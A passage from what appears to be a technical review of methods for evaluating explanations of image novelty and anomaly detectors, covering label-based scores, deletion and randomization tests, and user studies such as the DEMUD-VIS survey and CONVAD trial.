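Wang and colleagues calculate two scores, which they call faithfulness and completeness. Their "faithfulness" is agreement with the labels, so correctness is a better name for it here. Let v be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an ordinary defect with one type and one location, w is the number of wrong details and c the number of correct ones:

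correctness = v × (1 if w = 0, ½ if w = 1, ¼ if w = 2)

completeness = v × (½ + ¼c)

For a hazelnut with a crack at the top left, the scores work out like this:

| Explanation | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A crack at the top left | 1 | 1 |
| A crack | 1 | 0.75 |
| There is a defect | 1 | 0.5 |
| A crack at the bottom right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A hole at the bottom right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
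| No defect | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out a detail doesn't affect the correctness score but lowers the completeness score by a quarter of a point. A wrong detail lowers completeness by the same amount. The completeness score is necessary because a model could get a high correctness score by omitting all specific details. For a normal image, both scores depend only on the verdict.

To validate the method, two experts rated 440 explanations of MVTec images for correctness and 220 of those for completeness. One expert also rated explanations for VisA, another inspection dataset. AnomalyJev's correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with each expert's ratings, compared with 0.97 for the best large language models used as judges, which also received the image and the labels. For completeness, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.83. AnomalyJev was about 40 times faster than Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost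 about 150 times less.

The correlation of 0.94 is inflated, however, because half of the 440 explanations were for normal images, where the score depends only on the verdict and the correlation was 0.995. For structural defects, such as cracks and scratches, it was only 0.715, compared with about 0.84 for the large judges. Using the verdict alone would have given 0.87 overall. Both experts also co-wrote the paper, although they rated the explanations without knowing which model had written each one.

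AnomalyJev had not been trained on VisA's images or defect names, and the correlation for correctness on VisA was 0.87. Explanations of VisA images often give positions relative to a part of the object, which the grid can't represent.

Wang and colleagues then scored 11,586 explanations from 11 models. Five were specialized for anomalies: AnomalyGPT, AnomalyR1 and three versions of AnomalyThink. The six general models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The specialized models averaged 0.503 for correctness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the general models. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 11 models the test could easily miss a real difference.

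All the models had trouble with logical anomalies such as missing or misplaced parts. Their completeness scores were between 0.36 and 0.49 on MVTec LOCO and between 0.50 and 0.75 on MVTec AD.

AnomalyGPT came first for correctness, mostly because its formulaic answers contain few details that the labels can contradict. It often reports defects that aren't there, for example when it states how many anomalies there are, but AnomalyJev doesn't check counts. Both experts ranked AnomalyGPT fifth on the explanations they rated. Wang and colleagues say the human ratings confirm their rankings, but the two agree only roughly.

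Even a perfect score would not show why a model reached its verdict. A model could call a hazelnut defective because of an odd shadow and then write "crack", a common defect in hazelnuts. If the hazelnut did have a crack, the explanation would be correct but not faithful to how the model decided. Swapping "crack" and "hole" in the text would change AnomalyJev's score, but a different decision process that produced the same text would not.

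### Why fast discovery doesn't test the explanation

The discovery scores for DEMUD also rely on labels, in this case class labels, but they evaluate how the method selects images rather than how it explains them. The formula uses only the order of the selected images and the class of each, so the score would be the same if the accompanying explanation pictures were blurred or blank. Random selection, which offers no explanations, also gets a discovery score.

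A method can find novel content well but explain it poorly. Layer fc8 found new classes fastest but gave the least readable pictures. The static SVD with three components ranked the Martian magnesite high, but its residuals barely showed why. Discovery scores also don't count the dust-covered sensor as a discovery, because its class was not new.

To test the explanations, one would fix the list of selected images, produce several kinds of explanation for each, and compare them with a key that describes the novelty. The known dips in the magnesite spectrum are such a key, and comparing explanations with them revealed a difference between DEMUD and the static SVD that the rankings alone could not. For the mislabeled leopard cub, the key might be "spots instead of stripes". The class label "leopard" alone would confirm that the image was a good selection, but one couldn't use it to distinguish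 an explanation that shows the spots from one that shows the leaf.

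## Testing explanations when no correct answer is known

Most novel images come with no record of what is new about them, and often there is no single right answer. Lee and Wagstaff give the example of two English foxhounds in similar poses. DEMUD-VIS selected a brown and white one first and a black one 35th, and the explanation for the black one emphasized its coloring. They say that whether this difference makes it a new kind of thing depends on the level of detail that interests the user. The coat might matter to a breeder but probably not to someone cataloguing types of animal.

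The right explanation also depends on the reference set and the features. If the model had already processed a black Labrador, it might have accounted for the coat. A detector that uses SIFT features, which ignore color, couldn't mark the coat. These explanations could differ and still each be faithful to its own detector.

When no correct answer is known, researchers can still check whether an explanation has the properties that any faithful explanation of a particular detector should have. Each test catches some bad explanations and misses others.

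### Removing the marked region

The deletion test replaces the marked region with something neutral and scores the image again. It then does the same with a randomly placed region of equal size. The explanation passes if the novelty score falls much further for the marked region than for the random one, meaning the score depended on the marked region's content.

If removing a region barely changes the score, the region may be irrelevant, or it may matter in a way the test misses. PatchCore's score is the largest patch distance in the image, so if a bottle has two equally strange scratches, removing only one leaves the score unchanged. A score with an upper limit can also stay close to that limit after a region is removed. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports this problem for detectors of faked images and compares the ranks of regions instead.

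To test a whole map, one removes the pixels in order, starting with the highest value, and averages the share of the score that remains:

D = (1/n) × the sum over i of s(x with the top i pixels replaced) / s(x)

Here s is the novelty score and n is the number of pixels. A low D means the map ranked the important pixels first. The insertion test starts from a neutral image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these tests need no annotations, but their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

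### The fill can be novel too

An unnatural fill, such as a gray patch, tends to lower a classifier's confidence wherever it goes, so even a bad map can look good. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in such tests to the unnatural, isolated pixels that deletion leaves behind. In a novelty detector, the fill may instead raise the score, which makes the test unfair to a good map.

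Take the earlier row of six pixels with a dent in the fifth: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9. Suppose the model's reconstruction is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and replacing a pixel in the row doesn't change it. The novelty score, taken here as the sum of the squared errors, is 0.04. One map correctly marks the dent, and another wrongly marks the second pixel. The table shows the score after replacing the pixel each map marks.

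| Fill | Correct map (pixel 5) | Wrong map (pixel 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| Middle gray (0.5) | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Average of the image (0.6) | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Blur (average of the pixel and its two neighbors) | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| Average of the two neighbors | 0 | 0.200 |
| The model's reconstruction | 0 | 0.040 |

With the first three fills, the score rises even though the correct map marks the dent. The black fill also makes the wrong map look better than the correct one, because the model already predicts a dark pixel there. Averaging over several fills doesn't necessarily help. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tests explanations of classifiers with black, average and blurred fills and averages the results. In this example, that method would give 0.30 for the correct map and 0.15 for the wrong one, so the wrong map would be rated better.

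The last three fills all favor the correct map, but each has a weakness. Blurring leaves a trace of the dent, and would leave more of a larger one. Filling from the neighbors works here because the dent lies on an even surface, but at the edge of the part it creates a new error, as it did for pixel 2. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple version of this fill, called inpainting, to avoid visible artifacts.

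Another option is to fill each region with its own average color. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this hid less information from a classifier than using a single color everywhere. This method would be useless for the foxhound, since a black coat filled with its average color is still black. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, summarizing earlier work on classifiers, note that the outline of a filled region can also reveal information. For example, the detector may still flag a gray patch shaped like a scratch.

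For classifiers, ROAR avoids unfamiliar fills by retraining the network on images with the marked pixels already removed. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) objects that this takes a lot of computation and can't grade an individual explanation. Retraining a novelty detector on images with gray patches would make the patches expected, but it would also change the reference set, so the test would no longer be about the detector that produced the explanation.

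Filling with the model's reconstruction makes the most sense for novelty, because it contains only expected content. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, did this with sound recordings from a machine that planes wood. They turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, and trained autoencoders on recordings of normal operation. For each explanation, they replaced the marked parts with their reconstruction and ran the autoencoder again. Their score is

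FF = max(1 − e₂/e₁, 0)

where e₁ is the reconstruction error before the replacement and e₂ is the error after it. If the error falls from 10 to 4, FF is 0.6. If it rises to 12, FF is 0, so the score hides cases where the fill made the recording more novel.

The study compared six kinds of explanation for an ordinary autoencoder and for one that had learned to fill in hidden parts of the spectrogram. The second autoencoder's error map had the highest FF when the explanations marked only the few most anomalous parts. But error maps have an advantage in this test, because they mark where the recording and its reconstruction differ most, and the test then removes exactly those differences. If the reconstruction stayed fixed, as in the pixel example, no other map could lower the error faster.

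All six kinds of explanation also had a higher FF with the second autoencoder. Each autoencoder supplied its own fills, so the difference may be partly due to better fills from the second. In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced a one-second segment only if it overlapped an interval that people had marked as anomalous. This version therefore partly measures agreement with people, and it does not penalize a map for marking normal segments.

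### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that some saliency maps look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps without using a trained network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and computes the saliency map again. The paper does this cumulatively from the last layer back to the first, and also one layer at a time with the other layers left unchanged. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned and can't help anyone find the network's mistakes. The second test compares maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from a normally trained one.

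Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back to the pixels, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation between the maps stayed high if the signs were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Anyone who runs this test on a novelty map should therefore include the signs.

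Passing a weight-randomization test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a method can be sensitive to the weights and still give incorrect explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this sensitivity necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and recommends several random runs in case two maps look alike by chance. The test also has no obvious cutoff for passing. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), the correlations after randomizing the last layer ranged from 0.11 to 0.49 for seven methods, with 0.30 for Integrated Gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients, and reports that results depend on how one draws the random weights.

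Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two stronger objections. The first is that random noise passes these checks easily. A common measure of similarity between maps depends on how they vary together. Unrelated patterns of noise don't vary together, so a worthless map can get a nearly perfect result. They think this partly explains why noisy gradient maps do so well.

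Their second objection is that a faithful map may correctly stay similar after randomization. When they randomized only the later layers of VGG16, the water in a photograph with a lake was irrelevant both before and after. If the earlier layers don't respond to a pixel, the later layers can't depend on it, whatever their weights are. When they randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores also stayed similar, because connections that skip the layer carried much of the information past it.

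The weight-scrambling test can also disagree with deletion tests. Guided Backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues scrambled the weights, but it did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image. The result also depends on the images used, because almost any map will highlight a single object on a plain background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

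Researchers have also applied these tests to other systems, such as the object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). For a novelty detector such as PatchCore, one would randomize the feature network's weights, recompute the features of both the image and the reference set, and draw the map again. A map that barely changed would be a bad sign if the defect were subtle, but would mean little if it were a black hole in white cloth, which would probably stand out even with random features.

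With DEMUD-VIS, the test would be misleading. Its decoder learned to turn one network's features into pictures, so it would probably produce nonsense from a scrambled network's features. The pictures would then change completely, and the explanation would pass even if the original pictures were unrelated to the residual.

### Small changes and second opinions

A stability test makes small changes to an image, such as adding faint noise, and measures how much the explanation changes. One common measure is

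the average of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over many small random changes δ

where E(x) is the explanation of image x. If an explanation jumps around while the image and its score hardly change, a reader can't rely on the details.

An explanation can fail this test and still be faithful, because the detector may be unstable. In the earlier example, the patch memory holds metal at (4, 1) and rubber at (1, 3), where the two features are shine and roughness. A patch at (4.6, 5) is closest to the metal, at a distance of 4.04. It differs from the metal by (0.6, 4), so the explanation is that it is too rough. If its shine drops slightly, to (4.4, 5), the closest match becomes the rubber, at a distance of 3.94. The difference is now (3.4, 2), so the explanation is mostly that the patch is too shiny. The explanation changes even though the score hardly does, and both explanations correctly describe how the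 detector calculated the score. Averaging over several nearby matches would make the change more gradual.

A useless explanation can also pass the stability test. A map that always marks the center of the image is perfectly stable, and an edge detector would be fairly stable, but both would fail the randomization test. Random noise would pass the randomization test and fail the stability test, so it makes sense to use both tests.

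Another approach is to explain the same score with several methods and compare the results. If they disagree, at least one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because the methods can share the same bias or even perform the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for one common type of network without bias terms, two popular methods give the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so agreement among all three would count as only one piece of evidence.

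Agreement between different detectors is evidence that a feature of the image is unusual. If DEMUD with fc6 features and PatchCore both mark the spots on the leopard cub, the spots are more likely to be unusual, but PatchCore's map doesn't show whether they accounted for DEMUD's score.

### Changing the reference set

Because novelty is defined relative to a reference set, an explanation can also be tested by keeping the image fixed and changing that set. Once the model has processed some examples of the new content, that content should move from the residual to the reconstruction, and everything else should stay where it was. This is a suggested control, not an established benchmark.

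Suppose images of cubs have three features: stripes, spots and leaf. The reference set contains two tiger cubs, (8, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0), and the leopard cub is (1, 7, 3). As in DEMUD's linear model, the reconstruction can use any amount of stripes, because the two tigers differ only in stripes. The table shows what happens when we add one more image to the reference set and keep as many components as possible.

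| Added image | Reconstruction of the leopard | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 7, 3) | 7.6 |
| Another ordinary tiger cub, (7, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 7, 3) | 7.6 |
| A tiger cub with a leaf, (7, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 7, 0) | 7.0 |
| A cub with spots and no leaf, (7, 5, 0) | (1, 7, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 3.0 |

Adding either the leaf or the spots removes only that feature from the residual. The spots matter more, accounting for 49 of the 58 points in the squared score, while the leaf accounts for the other 9.

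It is best to check the score first, because the test can only evaluate the explanation if the score falls. If the score falls but the picture still shows the leaf as new, the picture doesn't reflect the model, and the explanation fails. If the score doesn't fall, the added images haven't made the leaf expected, perhaps because it appears in a different place or the model has too few components.

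The added images should contain the content in question and nothing else that is new. Adding a spotted cub on a leaf, (7, 7, 3), would remove the whole residual, so we couldn't tell the two causes apart. The ordinary tiger cub in the second row is a comparison. In a real set of photographs, almost any extra image gives the model a little more information, so one should compare the change with the effect of adding the same number of ordinary images.

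The main advantage of this test over deletion is that it leaves the image intact, so no removed region has to be filled in. DEMUD's residual vector passes almost automatically because DEMUD calculates it from the reference set, so the test is more useful for later outputs, such as a decoded picture or a written description. It would also reveal when a map simply highlights whatever object is in the photograph.

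Lee and Wagstaff's photographs of stonefly larvae, which all have a blue background, come close to showing this effect. The seventh photograph DEMUD-VIS selected was of a larva with light markings, and the residual showed the markings but not the blue. Lee and Wagstaff attribute the missing blue to the model having learned it from the earlier selections. This is the result the test predicts, but they didn't explain the same photograph using a reference set without blue backgrounds.

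### A score for sufficiency and minimality

Deletion and insertion can give a high score to a map that marks far too much. Singh and colleagues propose a score called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI) to fix this for classifiers:

MSI = base score − mask penalty

A threshold α divides the map into marked and unmarked pixels. The mask penalty is the share of the image that is marked. The base score combines two differences:

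- the network's accuracy when it receives only the marked pixels, minus its accuracy when it receives only the unmarked ones
- its average accuracy as the marked pixels appear, strongest first, minus its average accuracy as they disappear in the same order

In one example, two maps of the same handwritten digit both let the network recognize it, and their insertion and deletion results were nearly identical. Their base scores were also close, at 0.864 and 0.868. But the first map marked 24.7% of the image and the second marked 88.7%. Subtracting these fractions from the base scores gives MSI scores of 0.617 and −0.019.

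Singh and colleagues tested MSI on classifiers of altered handwritten digits, birds and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They compared several versions of Grad-CAM with their own method, LAX, which learns to produce small maps that still let the classifier get the answer right. With a ResNet18 network, LAX scored 0.582 on the digits, 0.18 on the birds and 0.007 on CIFAR-10. The best of the other methods scored 0.128, −0.019 and −0.206. They designed LAX to do well on MSI, so its higher scores show that the training worked but aren't independent evidence that MSI identifies better explanations.

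The threshold is another weakness. Singh and colleagues choose the threshold α that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset. Squaring all the values in a map preserves the ranking of the pixels but turns 0.6 into 0.36, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Two maps with the same ranking can therefore get different scores. Weighting accuracy and area equally is also a choice.

Singh and colleagues also wanted to handle images with more than one valid explanation. In one of their examples, the network recognized the image from either the marked or the unmarked pixels alone. Such a map scores poorly on deletion because the network can still use the remaining pixels. But the first difference in MSI is also zero for such a map, so a map has to mark all the relevant regions to score well on that difference.

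MSI doesn't carry over directly to novelty scores. LAX hides pixels by making them black, and an image that is black except for one small region would be very novel to most detectors, whichever region it was. A version for novelty would have to use expected content instead:

sufficiency = s(reconstruction with the marked region of x pasted in) / s(x)

necessity = 1 − s(x with the marked region replaced by its reconstruction) / s(x)

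In the earlier example, a bottle has two equally strange scratches and the map marks only one. If the novelty score is the largest patch distance, sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0. If the score is a sum of squared errors and the reconstruction stays fixed, both are 0.5. The right interpretation of these values therefore depends on how the detector calculates its score.

The area penalty would also cause problems. It is reasonable for scratches, but a faithful map for an overexposed photograph should mark the whole image, and it would get the largest possible penalty for doing so.

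### When the tests disagree

Similar tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures, two of which are illustrated here. Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a car. Its confidence is 85% when only the front wheel is visible and 50% when only the body is visible. Hiding only the front wheel lowers its confidence to 80%, because the back wheel is still visible, while hiding only the body lowers it to 20%. The wheel is therefore the better explanation of what is enough for the prediction, and the body is the better explanation of what the prediction depended on.

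Similarly, on Elrashid and colleagues' recordings, the error map had the best faithfulness score, but a saliency map agreed best with the intervals that people had marked.

Researchers have also started training explanation methods on the tests themselves. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion curve. A good insertion result is then weak evidence that the method works in other ways, so they also report results for stability and randomized weights, and their method does well on both. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimizes the insertion curve, to examine the computation inside the network that produces the result. It notes that a high insertion score shows only that the visible pixels were enough along that sequence of images.

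Shanklin and colleagues argue that more reliable measurement won't settle such disagreements, because "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons count. They think that choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses someone credit. In novelty detection, an engineer trying to learn why a detector keeps flagging good bottles needs to know what the score depends on, so deletion with expected content is a sensible test. A geologist looking through Mars images may only need to see enough of the novel content to recognize it, so sufficiency is more relevant.

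## Testing whether explanations help people

Only tests with people can show whether an explanation is useful. Researchers have run two such tests of DEMUD's explanations, a small trial with one expert and a large online survey.

### One scientist and 20 spectra

Wagstaff and colleagues ran the trial with a member of the science team for ChemCam, an instrument on the Curiosity rover. ChemCam fires a laser at a rock and records the spectrum of the light that comes off it, which shows what elements the rock contains. The spectra in the trial came from calibration samples on Earth, so the researchers knew the right answers.

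The scientist sorted DEMUD's first 20 selections into eight types of rock and mineral, first without explanations and then with them. Each explanation marked the 5% of wavelengths with the largest residuals, using an arrow from the expected value to the actual one and the element's name, if known. For the first sample of rhodochrosite, a manganese carbonate, the labels indicated more manganese and less iron and magnesium than expected. Earlier selections had included siderite, which contains iron, and olivine, which is high in magnesium.

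Accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, compared with 13% for guessing. On the first ten spectra, it rose from 40% to 90%. Converting these percentages into counts gives the results for the last ten as well:

| Correct answers | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 spectra | 4 | 9 |
| Last 10 spectra | 1 | 1 |
| All 20 | 5 | 10 |

The whole gain came from the first ten. On the last ten, the scientist got one right either way, about as many as guessing would get.

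Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that the early samples may have been easier, that the early explanations may have shown larger differences, or that the scientist got tired. The way DEMUD works could also be responsible, because a second sample of rhodochrosite would have little left in its residual to identify it, like the second daisy in the fruit example. Comparing the first sample of each type with later ones would test this idea.

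The fixed order is a problem because the scientist had already studied all 20 spectra before seeing any explanations. Practice could explain some of the improvement, although it would probably have helped with the last ten too. The element names alone may also have helped. It would have been useful to compare the explanations with labels on the tallest peaks in each spectrum, which require no model of what is expected.

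The test also had only one participant, which left too little data to rule out luck. At best, five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way 1 time in 16. Even a clear result would have applied only to this scientist.

*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) describes a more careful trial of this kind, in which two radiologists each examined the same 100 brain scans with and without AI assistance. They first practiced on two other cases. About 40 days passed between the two readings, so they had time to forget the scans.

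### The DEMUD-VIS survey

Lee and Wagstaff tested the decoded pictures on the general public. Participants viewed, in order, the first 20 images that DEMUD-VIS selected from the yellow collection. For each one, they answered whether it contained something new compared with the images they had already seen. They could choose "Yes" (a new type of object), "Some" (a new aspect of an object type), "Minor" (unimportant new details), "No" (a duplicate) or "Not sure / skip".

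The survey randomly assigned people to one of two versions. One showed only the image, and the other also showed the reconstruction, labeled "known content", and the residual, labeled "new content". Of the 399 people who responded, 280 finished.

| | Image only | Image with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share who finished | 80% | 61% |
| People who finished | 159 | 121 |
| Average time | 366 seconds | 457 seconds |
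| "Not sure" answers | 9 of 3,180 | 30 of 2,420 |

Lee and Wagstaff predicted that people with explanations would answer "Not sure" less often, but this group did so about four times as often as people without explanations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵), but the test treats all 5,600 answers as independent, even though each person gave 20 of them. "Not sure" was also the option for skipping an image, so two people who skipped most of their images could have produced nearly all of the 30 "Not sure" answers from the group with explanations. Only 0.7% of all answers were "Not sure", so the result provides little evidence about confidence.

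Another prediction was that people would answer "Yes" more often with explanations. There were slightly more "Yes" answers overall, but the difference was not significant. The explanations seemed to affect answers for six of the images. Three got more "Yes" answers with an explanation: corn next to a green can, a daisy with a yellow center instead of a brown one, and very green bananas with their stem. All three classes had appeared before. The other three got fewer, although each was the first of its class.

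With 20 images and a threshold of p = 0.05, about one image would pass by chance, and six passed. If the same threshold applied to every image and the images were independent, six or more would pass by chance about 3 times in 10,000. But the images are not independent, because the same people judged all 20, and a group that happened to be inclined to answer "Yes" would shift the results for many images at once. Some of the six differences are probably real, but we can't tell from the survey which ones.

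The images that got fewer "Yes" answers came second, third and fifth in the survey, while those that got more came 14th, 16th and 17th. Lee and Wagstaff suspect that the explanations confused people at first but became clearer with practice, and they recommend more training for future users. The survey order can't confirm that people improved with practice, because all the early images showed new classes and none of the later ones did.

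It is also unclear whether any of the changes were improvements. By the class labels, the right answer for the later images was "Some", since corn, daisies and bananas had all appeared already. The explanations therefore moved answers away from the labels on all six images. The labels may be too strict for the corn, because the can is a new type of object. But if a "Yes" for the corn counts as awareness of novelty, then the missing "Yes" answers for the three new classes must count as a loss of awareness.

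Some participants may also have answered "Yes" because of a picture's title. Every explanation included a picture titled "new content", even when the image had no important new content.

The largest problem is that many more people dropped out of one group than the other. Each group started with roughly 200 people, but about 40 quit the version without explanations and nearly 80 quit the longer version with explanations. Those who finished the longer version tended to have more education.

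Differences in who leaves the study could alone produce a difference in the answers. Suppose 200 people start each version, and half of them look closely enough to call the green can new. In the version without explanations, 20 people from each half leave, so 80 of the remaining 160 call it new, or 50%. In the version with explanations, 20 of the careful people and 58 of the others leave, so 80 of the remaining 122 call it new, or 66%, even though the explanations changed nobody's mind.

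### How much an expert needs to see

Accuracy isn't the only possible benefit of an explanation. It can also help an expert reach the same decision with less work. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, proposed a way to measure this. A sequential feature explanation is a list of an item's features, ordered from most to least important. The analyst sees one feature at a time and stops once there is enough information to call the item an anomaly. The measure of quality is the minimum feature prefix:

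MFP = the smallest i for which P(normal | first i features) ≤ τ

Here P is the analyst's probability that the item is normal, and τ is how low it must fall before the analyst decides. Siddiqui and colleagues average the result over τ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because analysts differ in how sure they need to be.

Take the daisy among lemons again, with invented probabilities:

| Order in which features appear | After 1 feature | After 2 | After 3 | Average MFP |
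|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark center, lines, yellow | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.67 |
| Yellow, dark center, lines | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.67 |

Starting with the color costs the analyst one extra feature on average, because a lemon is just as yellow.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared two main ways to order the features. The marginal method starts with the feature whose value is least probable under the detector's model, then repeatedly adds the feature that makes the combination least probable. The dropout method removes features and measures how much more normal the item looks without them. These methods resemble the insertion and deletion tests for anomaly maps.

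The comparison covered more than 10,000 small detection problems made from seven data sets with 3 to 11 features. Both methods needed fewer features than a random order. The marginal method was never significantly worse than dropout, and it was significantly better on four of the seven data sets. On a set of network intrusions with 41 features, the marginal method needed just over one feature on average. Siddiqui and colleagues think dropout does worse because removing a single feature often changes the score very little, which makes the first choices unreliable, and those choices matter most for the MFP.

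The analysts in these experiments were classifiers rather than people, with a separate one trained on the correct labels for each combination of features. This allowed a very large comparison, but it left out the effects of fatigue, misread charts and knowledge of geology. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that the results could depend on the type of classifier.

The measure would have another limitation even with human analysts. It counts only true anomalies, so it favors showing features in whatever order makes an item look strange fastest. That order could convince an analyst just as quickly that a harmless item is an anomaly. A study with people should therefore include false alarms and record wrong decisions as well as decision time. With images, the features could be regions or decoded concepts shown one at a time.

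### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested explanations of product defects on 32 people, who gave 582 responses. Their system, CONVAD, first predicts which named concepts apply to an image, such as "hole" or "visible ink". It then combines these predictions into a verdict and lists the concepts that contributed most. The researchers compared CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, which both describe defects in free text.

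Participants saw an image, the system's prediction, the explanation and a heatmap if there was one. They said whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. Stropeni and colleagues combined these answers with the true label to classify each explanation. An explanation that the participant found at least partly helpful was "effective" if they judged the prediction correctly and "misleading" if they judged it wrongly. All other explanations, including those that left the participant unsure, counted as "useless".

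| | AnomalyGPT | Anomaly-OV | CONVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fully helpful | 33.2% | 59.2% | 55.6% |
| Effective | 33.2% | 60.7% | 73.5% |
| Misleading | 18.4% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| Effective as a share of effective and misleading | 64% | 84% | 96% |

Anomaly-OV received the most "helpful" ratings, but it also misled people nearly four times as often as CONVAD, which a study measuring only helpfulness would have missed.

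The last row, calculated from the two above it, suggests another explanation for CONVAD's advantage. Someone who agrees with every prediction will be right as often as the system is. If CONVAD's predictions in the study were right 96% of the time, participants could have reached its score without learning anything from the concepts. Separate results for right and wrong predictions would settle this. The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it compares explanations only with each other and doesn't show that any of them improved people's judgment.

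*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept or reject a computer's alignment of a flat image with a three-dimensional one. Participants were right 54.7% of the time on their own, about 71% with an AI's advice, and 68.1% with both advice and explanations. The explanations helped slightly with some of the AI's errors, but people still often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. Even so, they gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when they had explanations.

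In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models made people rely on the AI more, mostly when its prediction was wrong. People's accuracy did not change meaningfully.

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results for diagnosing anomalies. Thirty people worked with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, in one session with explanations and one without. Their performance, trust and confidence were all higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. This would be worrying if people trusted a bad agent as much as a good one, but with about ten people per accuracy level, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

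These tasks differ from judging novelty in a series of images, and only Stropeni and colleagues tested explanations of visual anomalies. Still, two of the experiments found that explanations changed trust or reliance without improving accuracy. Studies that measure only what people think of an explanation could miss this lack of improvement. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, has 128 participants and includes an anomaly heatmap of a circuit board, but its outcomes are perceived understanding and perceived trust.

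Researchers also can't assume that people read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) placed an attention test inside its explanations and found that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. Participants who made their first choice in under two seconds were about as accurate (65.4%) as those who took more than 20 seconds (64.6%), so speed was not a sign of carelessness and removing fast participants would not have solved the problem.

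### A design that avoids these problems

A better study of novelty explanations would start with a task that has a checkable answer. In each trial, participants could look at eight reference images and then a ninth, and decide whether the ninth contains something new and, if so, whether it is a color, a pattern, an extra object or a missing part. The experimenters would plant a novelty in the ninth image in half of the trials. Using a separate reference set for each trial would also let them shuffle the trials, which they can't do with DEMUD's sequence because each explanation depends on the images before it.

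Without images that contain nothing new, a test can't distinguish better judgment from a greater tendency to answer "new". Suppose there are 40 images, 20 of them with a planted change. Without explanations, people call 12 of the changed images and 4 of the unchanged ones new, which makes 28 correct answers. With explanations, they call 16 of the changed images and 8 of the unchanged ones new, so they answer "new" 50% more often but still get 28 right.

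Some of the explanations tested should be wrong or come from a detector that missed the change, because a study that shows only good explanations would not measure the harm that bad ones can do. In *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that imperfect explanations affect both how much people rely on an AI and how well they perform with it.

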